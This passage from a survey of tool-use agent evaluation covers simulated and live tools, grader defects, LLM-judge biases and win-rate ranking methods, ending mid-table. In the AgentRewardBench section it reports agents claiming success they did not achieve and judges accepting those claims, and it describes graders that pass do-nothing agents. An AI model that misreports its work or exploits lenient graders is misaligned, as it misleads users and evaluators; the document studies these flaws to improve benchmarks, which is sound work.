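All seven calls use the same stored data, so the meeting ID from the fifth call still works in the sixth. The data is arranged as a tree in which a user has calendars and a calendar has events.

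MCP-Persona still uses GPT-4o as a judge, but gives it better evidence than the agent's own account. For a step that changes data, a program retrieves the actual change, and the judge decides whether it meets the request. The judge agreed with people on 91.5% of 970 steps from GPT-5's attempts. Some disagreements arose because the judge penalised agents for succeeding with a different tool from the planned one.

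To test the rebuilt tools, the team took 50 recorded interactions with Lark's 14 tools, half successful and half failed. So that no tool failed merely because of missing data, they worked out from each recording what data must have existed before the call, loaded it and repeated the call. A language model then judged whether each response was a success or a failure.

| | Rebuilt from recordings | Baseline, from documentation only |
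|---|---|---|
| Successful calls that also succeeded | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Failed calls that also failed | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Overall agreement | 94% | 58% |
| Similarity of wording (BLEU, out of 100) | 74 | 23 |

The baseline rejected more than half of the valid calls, often because of rules that the real tools did not have. Its error messages were also generic, while Lark's real ones had specific codes and formats. An agent that received only a generic error would have less information for correcting its call.

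With only 50 calls, fewer than four per tool, the true agreement for the rebuilt tools could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. It is also unclear from the test's description whether those calls were separate from the recordings used to write the code. If they were not, the 94% partly measures how well the code reproduces the examples it was built from.

The comparison mainly shows the value of recordings, not that code is better than a language model. StableToolBench's simulator also had recorded examples, so the baseline's 58% can't be used to estimate that simulator's accuracy. The team restored the correct data before every call, so the test could not show whether errors build up over a sequence like the seven calls above.

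### LiveMCP-101: a new reference answer for every test

*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen et al., 2025) uses 260 live tools on 41 servers. One of its easier tasks asks for a file listing the titles and links of the five newest unresolved issues in Kubernetes, an open-source software project. Anyone can open a new issue at any time, so a stored answer would soon be wrong.

Each task instead has a stored plan for finding the answer. The plan for this one is to search GitHub for the five newest open Kubernetes issues, then write the results to a file. OpenAI's o3 model drafted the plans for all 101 tasks. Yin and colleagues corrected them with the help of language models, which took about 120 hours of expert time, and checked each task in at least three runs.

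During a test, two agents start at the same time. GPT-4.1 follows the plan exactly and produces the reference answer. The agent under test receives only the request and a set of 76 to 125 tools, many of them irrelevant. GPT-4.1 then compares the two results and gives a score from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as a success. A list with four of the five issues might get a 4, which would count as a failure but contribute $(4-1)/4 = 0.75$ to the agent's average result score, which is a separate measure.

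The agent can find the issues another way, because the success rate depends only on the result and the judge grades the route separately. Judging is also easier than in ToolEval, because the judge can compare the answer with a correct one. Yin and colleagues had experts grade 30 tasks for each of six models. The experts' agreement with the judge on the results was above 0.85 for every model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

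The method works only if the plan is right. Another task is to find the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but the published plan uses the search term "AI art generator tutorial". If Yin and colleagues used that plan for scoring, an agent that searched for the requested phrase would probably get different videos and fail.

Running the agents together reduces the effect of changes in the services but doesn't remove it, since someone could open a Kubernetes issue between the two searches. Tasks that change shared data are a bigger problem. If a museum in Lyon had only two tickets left, the reference agent might buy them and leave none for the agent under test.

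GPT-5 had the highest success rate on LiveMCP-101 in 2025, at 58.4% overall and 39.0% on the hardest tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 35.6% without the plans. No scores for newer models appear to be available, so these figures are a poor guide to current agents. *AnyAct* (2026) reports 93.6% on LiveMCPBench, another set of live MCP tasks, but those tasks need about half as many tool calls on average.

### Gecko and SynthTools: simulators with added checks

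Some designs keep a language model as the simulator but give it less to decide. Gecko, by Zhang and colleagues, does this by checking arguments and keeping a running summary of earlier calls. If the summary lists three apples in a shopping cart and the agent removes one, a language model updates the count to two before the simulator writes its next response.

Gecko's argument checks accepted every valid call in Zhang and colleagues' test, so their strictness did not hurt careful agents. Gecko needs only a tool's specification, which let the researchers simulate 8,578 tools from a single benchmark. Because agents use Gecko only to rehearse, a simulation error does less damage than it would in a final score.

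*SynthTools* separates checking a call from answering it. Its checks resemble Gecko's and can catch, for example, a start date after the end date. Only if a call passes does a language model write the response, using a record of the current state, so a booking tool can report that a flight is full.

A language model also invented the 85,447 tools. Another model audited the simulator's responses to 8 to 10 test calls per tool, and the team removed tools for which the simulator made more than one mistake, leaving 73,883. In a separate check, the auditing model was right in 680 of 698 cases. The audit makes the remaining tools more reliable, but it also favors tools that a language model can easily imitate. That matters little for training agents, the main purpose of *SynthTools*, but it would make a benchmark less representative of real services.

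### Labour, coverage and drift

| | ToolSandbox | MCP-Persona | LiveMCP-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Hand-written programs and a few live services | Programs written by a language model from recordings | Live services |
| Tools | 34 | 140, of which 78 are personal | 260 |
| Tasks | 1,032 | 173 | 101 |
| Basis for grading | Required and forbidden events | Judge's verdict on each step | Judge's comparison with a new reference answer |

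All three are far smaller than ToolBench, which has 16,464 APIs. ToolSandbox's 1,032 tasks are probably 129 different ones, each in eight versions, because Lu and colleagues tested eight ways of presenting the tools, such as with unhelpful names, and the number of tasks in every category is a multiple of eight. One expert wrote the tasks and another checked them. Lu and colleagues list the work of writing milestones as an obstacle to adding more.

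Writing checks can take longer than writing tools. Each of the 127 tasks in *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took three to five hours of expert time, even with help from language models, and the checking programs average about 210 lines. Language models can do more of the work of writing tools. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro writes whole applications in Python, including their databases, though someone still has to find the mistakes in that code.

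A program that simulates a service stays the same when the real service changes. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes by repeating recorded calls on more than 100 live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned the recorded result. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different, and 0.4% had clearly broken. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. The share of unchanged results was 90% for developer tools but 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly and government sources.

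These results support Yin and colleagues' decision to recompute the answers. Kamiński and colleagues replay recorded responses so that every agent faces the same conditions. But a call that resembles nothing in the recording returns an error, so an agent that takes an entirely new route fails even if that route would have worked on the live service. StableToolBench's cache has similar gaps, but its simulator fills them.

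### When the program is wrong

Checking by program avoids relying on a judge's opinion, but errors are still possible. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined 34 data-changing tools across four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. One was in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Its tool for adding mobile data is described as requiring an active line, but the code that should enforce this was disabled, so the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and charged the customer $80.

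On test paths built to trigger this defect, the grader rewarded agents for adding data to a suspended line but failed them once the tool was repaired. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the defect, so its effect on published scores may be small.

In another benchmark, AgentDojo, a car rental tool included the end time in its confirmation but did not save it with the booking. Language models made the same kind of mistake in EnvSimBench, producing a correct message but wrong data. In MedAgentBench, which simulates health records, the tool reports that each change succeeded but never changes a record. Its designers documented this choice, but the agent has no way to know about it. The grader checks the agent's request and the success message, so it cannot detect whether any record changed.

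Even when the tools work, the final check can be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) tested graders with deliberately wrong attempts and found weaknesses in 57 of τ²-bench's 146 tasks. In 33, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that was nearly right. In the other 24, an agent that did nothing passed the comparison of the final data. Wu and colleagues guard against such errors by altering the final data by hand and confirming that their programs detect both successes and failures.

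Programs that grade agents can also be too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failure verdicts in five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong, because either the grader had rejected a correct solution or the task itself was broken. The error rate was 17.5% in OSWorld, where agents operate ordinary desktop software, but the audit confirmed no errors among 24 failures in WorkArena, where programs check business records.

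The grader in *DynamicMCPBench* was stricter still. It looks for required events, much like ToolSandbox's, and people agreed with it on only 74% of one model's 750 results. They accepted about 95% of its passes, so most of the disagreement was over failures. If the verdicts they reviewed match the model's published score of 48.5%, the share of failures they accepted, $x$, satisfies

$$0.485 \times 0.95 + 0.515x = 0.74$$

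which gives $x \approx 0.54$. People would then have disputed nearly half of the failures, and by their standard the model would have succeeded on about 70% of the tasks. Kamiński and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds for this reason.

That 74% equals GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy in StableToolBench when it judged whether an answer solved a task. The figures show that a program isn't automatically more accurate than a language model, but they don't show that the two graders are equally good, because the tasks were different. The program's advantage is that it makes the same mistake every time, so researchers can find the mistake, correct it and rescore the old attempts. A consistent mistake can still favour one agent over another if, for example, one of them often takes routes that the designers didn't expect.

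### When there is no end state to check

Many requests, including the Lyon example, only ask for information, so there is no changed data to check. Checking for required events could confirm that the agent called a forecast tool and a museum directory, but not that it reported their responses correctly.

Scale AI's MCP-Atlas benchmark scores such answers by dividing what a good answer should contain into separate claims. A language model gives each claim 1 point if it is correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if incorrect, and an answer passes if the average is at least 0.75. Suppose the Lyon request had four claims, one for the forecast and one for each of three museums. Path B would get three right and just pass, while Path A would score 0.25 and fail.

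This gives the judge much narrower questions than asking which path is better. But the claims would have to name particular museums, so an agent that found three other open museums would fail despite giving a good answer. Designers can avoid this by asking only questions with a single right answer, as Yin and colleagues try to do, though this excludes the open-ended requests for which pairwise comparison is most useful.

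## Biases of judges that compare two attempts

A judge's random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, but a bias favours one side. If a judge likes long answers, the wordier agent gains across tasks, and adding more tasks makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Asking the judge the same question again doesn't help either. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B, which repeated its own verdicts most consistently, was also the most swayed by the order of the two answers.

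Most measurements of these biases come from chat answers, which are much shorter than solution paths and contain no tool calls.

### Which answer comes first

Suppose two agents are equally good, and the judge picks whichever path comes first 60% of the time. An agent that always comes first gets a win rate of 60% and looks clearly better. If the judge sees every pair in both orders, the same agent wins 60% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 40% of the others:

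$$\frac{0.60 + 0.40}{2} = 0.50$$

Another repair is to count a win only if the same path wins in both orders, and to count contradictory verdicts as a tie. If the two verdicts are independent, the agent wins both with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ and loses both equally often, so the remaining 52% of pairs are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the agent's win rate is again 50%. With ties counted this way and a judge that must pick a winner each time, the two repairs always give the same win rate, because both count a contradictory pair as half a win.

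*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used the tie rule after finding a strong order bias in early judges. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice to get pairs of similar quality, then had three judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75% of the pairs. That share fell to 11% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so the label "Assistant A" was part of the cause.

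Many newer judges are less affected by the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues measured the first answer's share of wins on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. The share was within half a percentage point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but differed from 50% by 8.3 points for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the figures may differ in ordinary use.

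The average can be near zero even when verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When the two answers switched order, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

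*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it tested for this bias with pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues had already found that judges reliably call identical answers a tie. Two different answers of about the same quality are a harder test. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order bias is strongest when the candidates are close, which is also when a small bias can change which agent ranks higher.

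Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, estimated order bias with a model of the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma\big(q_1 - q_2 + c(x_1 - x_2) + \kappa\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities of the two answers. The term $x$ is 1 for an answer with extra elaboration and 0 for a terse one, $c$ is the judge's bias toward elaboration, and $\kappa$ is the judge's bias toward the first position. When two answers have the same quality and style, the judge picks the first with probability $\sigma(\kappa)$.

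Xu and colleagues measured that probability on short factual answers. The table compares their measurements with results from *BayesJudge* (2026) for the same judges on summaries.

| Judge | Factual answers: first of two equal answers chosen (%) | Summaries: pairs whose verdict depended on order | Share of those pairs with the second answer chosen both times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 329 | 83 |
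| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48 | 142 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51 | 908 | 87 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no order bias when judging factual answers but a very strong bias when judging summaries. Benchmark designers therefore have to measure a judge's order bias on their own pairs instead of relying on another study's measurement.

By the same formula, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would choose the first of two equal answers about 80% of the time. It still identified every best answer in Xu and colleagues' experiment, because each pair appeared in both orders and the quality differences were large enough for it to detect.

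Swapping the order makes a comparison fair, but it can't recover the information that a biased judge ignores. Suppose an agent would win 70% of its comparisons if the judge had no order bias. If the judge has the 60% preference from the first example, the agent wins 78% in the favoured position and 61% in the other, for an average of 69%. DeepSeek-chat's bias towards the second position was much stronger, with $\kappa = -2.40$. Under that bias, the same agent wins 96% in one position and 17% in the other, for an average of 57%.

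If the judge sees every agent's attempt in the same position relative to the baseline's, as may happen in ToolEval, order bias pushes all the agents' win rates in the same direction. Their ranking might not change, but a 50% win rate would no longer mean that an agent was as good as the baseline.

### Longer and tidier answers

Zheng and colleagues tested the preference for length with 23 answers containing a numbered list. They used GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items in front of the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

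The amount of detail a model is asked for can have a large effect on its published win rate. AlpacaEval, which inspired ToolEval, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, with its own standard answers, changing only how much detail it was asked for. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

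Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh(\Delta / s) + \text{instruction}\big)$$

The first term is the difference between the two models, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The $\tanh$ function flattens out, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. Dubois and colleagues get the corrected win rate by setting the length term to zero. The range for GPT-4 Turbo shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the corrected ranking of models matched human votes slightly better, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94.

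Measurements on newer judges seem to conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. But they used ordinary answers, whose quality can vary with length, so a correlation near zero doesn't isolate a judge's length bias. When Xu and colleagues held the content equal, GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate answer every time. It penalised obvious filler, so it was responding to apparent substance rather than word count. Elaboration had much less effect on stronger models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, although the researchers tested Opus on only one set of answers.

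Soumik also had the judges compare answers of different lengths with equivalent content. The longer answer's share of verdicts exceeded the shorter one's by 44 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter answer by 12. All five judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they could recognise when extra length was useful.

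Formatting mattered more than length in the same study. Four of the five judges preferred an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose, by 40 to 76 points. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. An agent that presents its forecast and museums as a list could therefore beat one that found the same information but presented it in plain prose.

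Xu and colleagues use their own formula to explain a weakness of length control. If every answer has its own unknown quality, we can raise each elaborate answer's quality by any amount $\delta$ and lower $c$ by the same amount, and every predicted verdict stays the same. So even with more comparisons, we can't tell whether the elaborate answers are better or the judge is biased toward them. The AlpacaEval regression avoids this exact problem by giving each model one overall quality and using the variation in length among its answers. But we still can't tell from the regression whether the judge preferred an answer because it was longer or because it contained more.

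Correcting a judge for length can make it more or less accurate, depending on the data. Correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86% on pairs that researchers had built to make the worse answer look attractive. On summaries, where people also tended to prefer longer ones, a length correction lowered the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%. In the Lyon example, Path B's answer is longer because it names two museums, so a correction that treated the extra length as padding would take away some of the credit it deserves.

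### Answers from the judge's own family

Self-preference is harder to measure than order bias, because a strong model's answers ought to win often. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers did not conclude that self-preference existed.

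Later studies use stricter comparisons. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own bad answer than a similarly bad answer from another model. Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one 40% of the time, and picks a comparable model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Only five percentage points are then self-preference, and the other 35 come from the judge's difficulty with the questions.

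*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how judges rank their own medical answers with how outside judges rank the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it seems to come from the style or content of the judges' own text. *UDA* (2025) reports more mixed results, with some models overrating their own answers by as much as 90% relative to other judges and others underrating theirs by as much as 38%.

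Self-preference can extend to related models, though the effect may be small. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a simple difference in scores may reflect better answers rather than family preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses, and still found Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 modestly more lenient towards their own families. The judges graded responses one at a time, so self-preference does not depend on comparing two answers.

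Having outside judges compare StableToolBench's pairs would show whether GPT-4 Turbo gained from judging its own runs.

### Judging a whole agent run

A solution path gives the judge more to read and more chances to make a mistake. It may contain thousands of words of tool output, along with the agent's account of what it did. If that account is wrong, the only evidence of the error may be a single line in the log.

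*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by agents that used websites. The judges graded one run at a time. Six experts labelled the runs as successes or failures, and when a second expert labelled some of the same runs, the two experts agreed 89.3% of the time.

No judge had a precision above 70%, which means that at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. GPT-4o did best, with a precision of 69.8%, and it recognised 83.1% of the real successes. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

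$$\frac{0.831}{0.698} \approx 1.19$$

so it reported about 19% more successes than the experts did.

Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's account of its own work. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A third put a box of cereal in the cart but didn't buy it, and the judge counted this as a purchase.

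If the judge had overrated every agent equally, the ranking would have stayed the same. The table shows success rates on WebArena, one of the benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts (%) | GPT-4o as judge (%) | The benchmark's own program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

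The judge overrated Qwen2.5-VL by 19 points and GPT-4o by 8, so it ranked Qwen2.5-VL first even though GPT-4o was nine points ahead. The judge was also GPT-4o, so this is the opposite of self-preference. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 78 tasks, so the reversed order could be chance, but it shows how an agent can benefit from making claims that the judge is likely to accept. The benchmark's program also ranked the two agents in the wrong order, because it rejected many valid answers.

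Later work on agent runs also mostly grades each run separately. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to learn grading criteria from runs that a program has already marked as successes or failures. A judge can then use the criteria where running such a program would be too costly or unsafe. There appear to be few human checks of paired tool-use paths beyond the small ones for ToolBench and StableToolBench, which used judges from 2023 and 2024.

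One other check compares a win rate with people's opinions, though only of final answers. In *ToolPlanner*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on ToolBench and had ChatGPT compare each agent's answers with ToolBench's reference answers. For 100 of the tasks, they had two crowd workers compare the new agent's answers directly with those of GPT-4 and ToolLLaMA.

| ToolPlanner compared with | Both completed the request (%) | ToolPlanner better (%) | Other agent better (%) | Neither completed it (%) |
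|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA with DFS | 47.5 | 26.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

On the same tasks, ToolPlanner had a win rate of 75% against the reference answers, while GPT-4 had 63% with DFS and 54% with ReAct. Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did worse when the workers judged its answers than when ChatGPT did. They noticed that GPT-4 sometimes failed to use a tool and ended by asking the user for more parameters. ChatGPT may have rated this as reasonable, but the workers did not.

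That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The workers compared two agents with each other, while the judge compared each agent with a reference, so the percentages would differ even if people and ChatGPT had the same preferences. The workers also did not see the tool calls. Asking the user a question can also be the right response when a request lacks essential information. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) deliberately left details out of some requests and gave agents credit for asking about them. ToolBench has no user to reply, so its judge needs an explicit rule for responses that ask a question.

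### Comparing two paths or grading each one

Zheng and colleagues give two arguments for comparing answers in pairs. A judge that grades one answer at a time may miss small differences between two good answers, and single-answer scores may shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. StableToolBench's results fit the second argument, since changing the judge moved win rates less than pass rates. However, GPT-4 Turbo was about equally accurate at judging single attempts and at comparing two.

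Comparing two attempts can turn a trivial preference into a large lead. Suppose two agents find the same forecast and museums, but one formats its answers more neatly. A judge that grades them separately might pass both every time, giving each a 100% pass rate. A judge that has to choose might pick the neater answer every time, giving that agent a 100% win rate. GPT-4o mini behaved like this when Xu and colleagues gave it pairs with equal content. When one answer in a pair was attractive but worse, it preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, while people did so 13% of the time.

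These results show that superficial preferences can decide comparisons, but not that comparing answers makes judges more superficial. Testing that would require having the same judge compare answers and also grade each one separately. Single grades also have serious faults, as the false successes in *AgentRewardBench* show.

For tool use, I would grade each path separately first, then compare only the pairs in which both succeeded. A judge needs to see only one agent's path to decide whether that agent booked the tickets, and a rival's more polished answer can only distract from that. The judge needs to see both paths when deciding which of two good answers is more helpful. ToolEval does roughly this, except that it also compares pairs of failures.

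### Testing the remedies

Swapping the order of the two answers corrects only for a judge's preference for one position. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, biased judges found 61% of the best answers with or without swapping, because they still preferred more elaborate answers. A simple statistical adjustment for elaboration raised the figure to 85%, but this worked because the researchers had built the answers so that elaboration was unrelated to quality.

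Designers who don't know whether length is a sign of quality can test the correction on a few pairs that people have labelled. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that applies the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with those labels at least as well as the original verdicts do. With ten or more labels, the rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But it applied a helpful correction only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with 40.

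Using several judges can also reduce bias, but how much depends on whether they share it. Suppose one judge favours its own model family's agent by 15 points and two judges from other families favour neither agent. Averaging all three leaves a bias of five points, and dropping the related judge removes it. A mixed panel would reduce formatting bias much less, since Soumik found the same preference in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

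Explicit criteria have helped in some tests. Soumik had judges score five criteria, reason step by step and compare each pair in both orders. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, agreement with people rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not statistically clear. Reasoning alone gave Claude 7.3 of its 11.5 points, so the criteria may have contributed little. The method also records a tie when the two orders give different results, and a tie counts as correct if people called one, so some of the gain may come from extra ties. Criteria seem to be a weak defence against self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports that Pombal and colleagues found this bias even when the criteria were fully objective.

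The most useful criteria for solution paths concern facts in the log. Somerstep and colleagues grade separately whether an agent made the right calls, followed the intended steps and supported its claims with tool responses. Kimi K2.5 averaged 4.08 out of 5 for following the steps but made only about 60% of the required calls correctly, a difference that a single overall grade could have hidden.

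A judge may not use the evidence it is given. When Lù and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge agents from their actions and reasoning alone, its precision was 60.7%. Adding a screenshot of the final web page raised precision to 64.5%, but then adding a text version of the page lowered it to 62.1%.

A program that makes a narrower check may work better than a longer prompt. In the Lyon example, it could search the tool responses for each museum named in the answer and pass any missing names to the judge. This would catch an agent that listed museums from memory, but it would not catch a museum that the simulator had invented.

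## From verdicts to rankings: baselines, ties and sampling error

Even with an unbiased judge, win rates compare the ranked agents only indirectly. The judge compares each agent's path with that of a baseline agent, never with another ranked agent's. Readers therefore have to infer whether agent A is better than agent B from how often each one beat the baseline.

Suppose A beats the baseline on 70 of 100 tasks and B beats it on 65, with no ties. A consistent judge would prefer A to B on any task where A won and B lost, but could prefer either agent where both won or both lost. If all of B's wins came on tasks that A also won, there would be only five tasks where A won and B lost, and A could beat B on anywhere from those five to all 100. If their wins overlapped as little as possible, A could beat B on 35 to 70 tasks.

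### Estimating who would win

Researchers usually narrow this range with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent $i$ a single strength $\beta_i$. The chance that one agent beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

If the baseline's strength is zero, A's is $\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$ and B's is $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. The model then predicts that A beats B with probability

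$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.85 - 0.62)}} \approx 0.56$$

The same five-point gap implies a larger difference between the agents near the top of the scale. If the two agents had beaten the baseline 95% and 90% of the time, the model would predict that the first beats the second 68% of the time.

When a judge has compared many different pairs of agents, researchers estimate each agent's strength by choosing the values that make all the results most likely. If the judge compares every agent only with a single baseline, this gives the same ranking as plain win rates, because the agent with the higher win rate always gets the higher strength. Estimating strengths improves on plain win rates only if the judge also compares the ranked agents with each other.

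### Circular verdicts

The model gives each agent a single number, which fails if a judge's preferences are circular. Suppose a third attempt at the Lyon request, Path C, names three museums but takes one from the language model's memory. A judge might prefer Path B to Path A because it names two museums, and Path C to Path B because it names three. The same judge might prefer Path A to Path C because the agent in Path A admitted a failure, while the agent in Path C made something up.

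Agent A might beat B, B might beat C and C might beat A, each 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to only the first two results would predict that A beats C 69% of the time, but A wins only 40%. Fitted to all three results, the model gives the agents equal strengths and predicts 50% for every pair. The ranking also depends on the baseline. If C is the baseline, B ranks above A, 60% to 40%, even though A usually beats B.

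In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with AlpacaEval's chat instructions. They took three models at a time and had a judge compare each pair of answers twice in each order. The table gives the share of instructions on which the verdicts formed a circle.

| The three models | GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge (%) |
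|---|---|---|
| First well ahead of second, second well ahead of third | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| First well ahead of second, second close to third | 6.0 | 22.5 |
| First close to second, second well ahead of third | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| All close | 8.5 | 20.9 |

A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was not much more consistent than chance. GPT-4 Turbo was far more consistent, but least so when the models were closely matched.

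These circles mostly disappeared in the totals. Across 20 models, Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no three whose overall win rates formed a circle, as long as the judge saw every pair in both orders. The rankings still changed with the baseline, for example when it was Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Opus. Rankings can change this way without a circle. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats the baseline 70% of the time, and B beats the baseline 72% of the time. There is no circle, because A beats B and both beat the baseline, but ranking the agents by their win rates against the baseline puts B first.

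Comparing every pair of models and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, from 0.950 to 0.964. The number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added, so the researchers also tested a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. In a list of 20, a new model then meets about five opponents instead of 19, and the ranking is almost the same.

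### Strong and weak baselines

A benchmark limited to one baseline should probably choose an average model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ranked 22 models on 750 chat requests, using each model in turn as the baseline. They compared each ranking with one built from all 231 pairs of models and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows results for five of the baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

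| Baseline | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |

The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline on both measures. Using it as the baseline put about 21 of the 231 pairs in a different order from the all-pairs ranking, compared with five for Gemma, a middling model. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was nearly as bad as o3 on the first measure.

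A very strong or very weak baseline separates models poorly because it wins or loses against all of them. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat all the other models, so those requests did not separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a request informative for two models if the two get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of requests were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share for any baseline. They found that the choice of baseline affected the rankings about as much as the choice of judge.

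StableToolBench's baseline, GPT-3.5 Turbo with ReAct, has the opposite problem from o3 because it is now very weak. *MIRROR* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that reviews its plans and tool calls before acting on them. With GPT-4o, the agent beat a GPT-3.5 baseline on 140 of the 153 tasks in the I1-Cat. group. A better agent could raise that score only on the remaining 13 tasks, even if it gave much better answers on the other 140.

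Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing two or three agents directly. A fixed baseline is more useful for a long list of agents, or when it is a natural point of comparison, such as an agent's previous version.

### Three ways to count a tie

Suppose a judge compares each of two agents with the same baseline on 100 tasks. The first three rows of this table show the verdicts, and the other rows show the win rate under three common rules.

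| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 45 | 52 |
| Losses | 25 | 40 |
| Ties | 30 | 8 |
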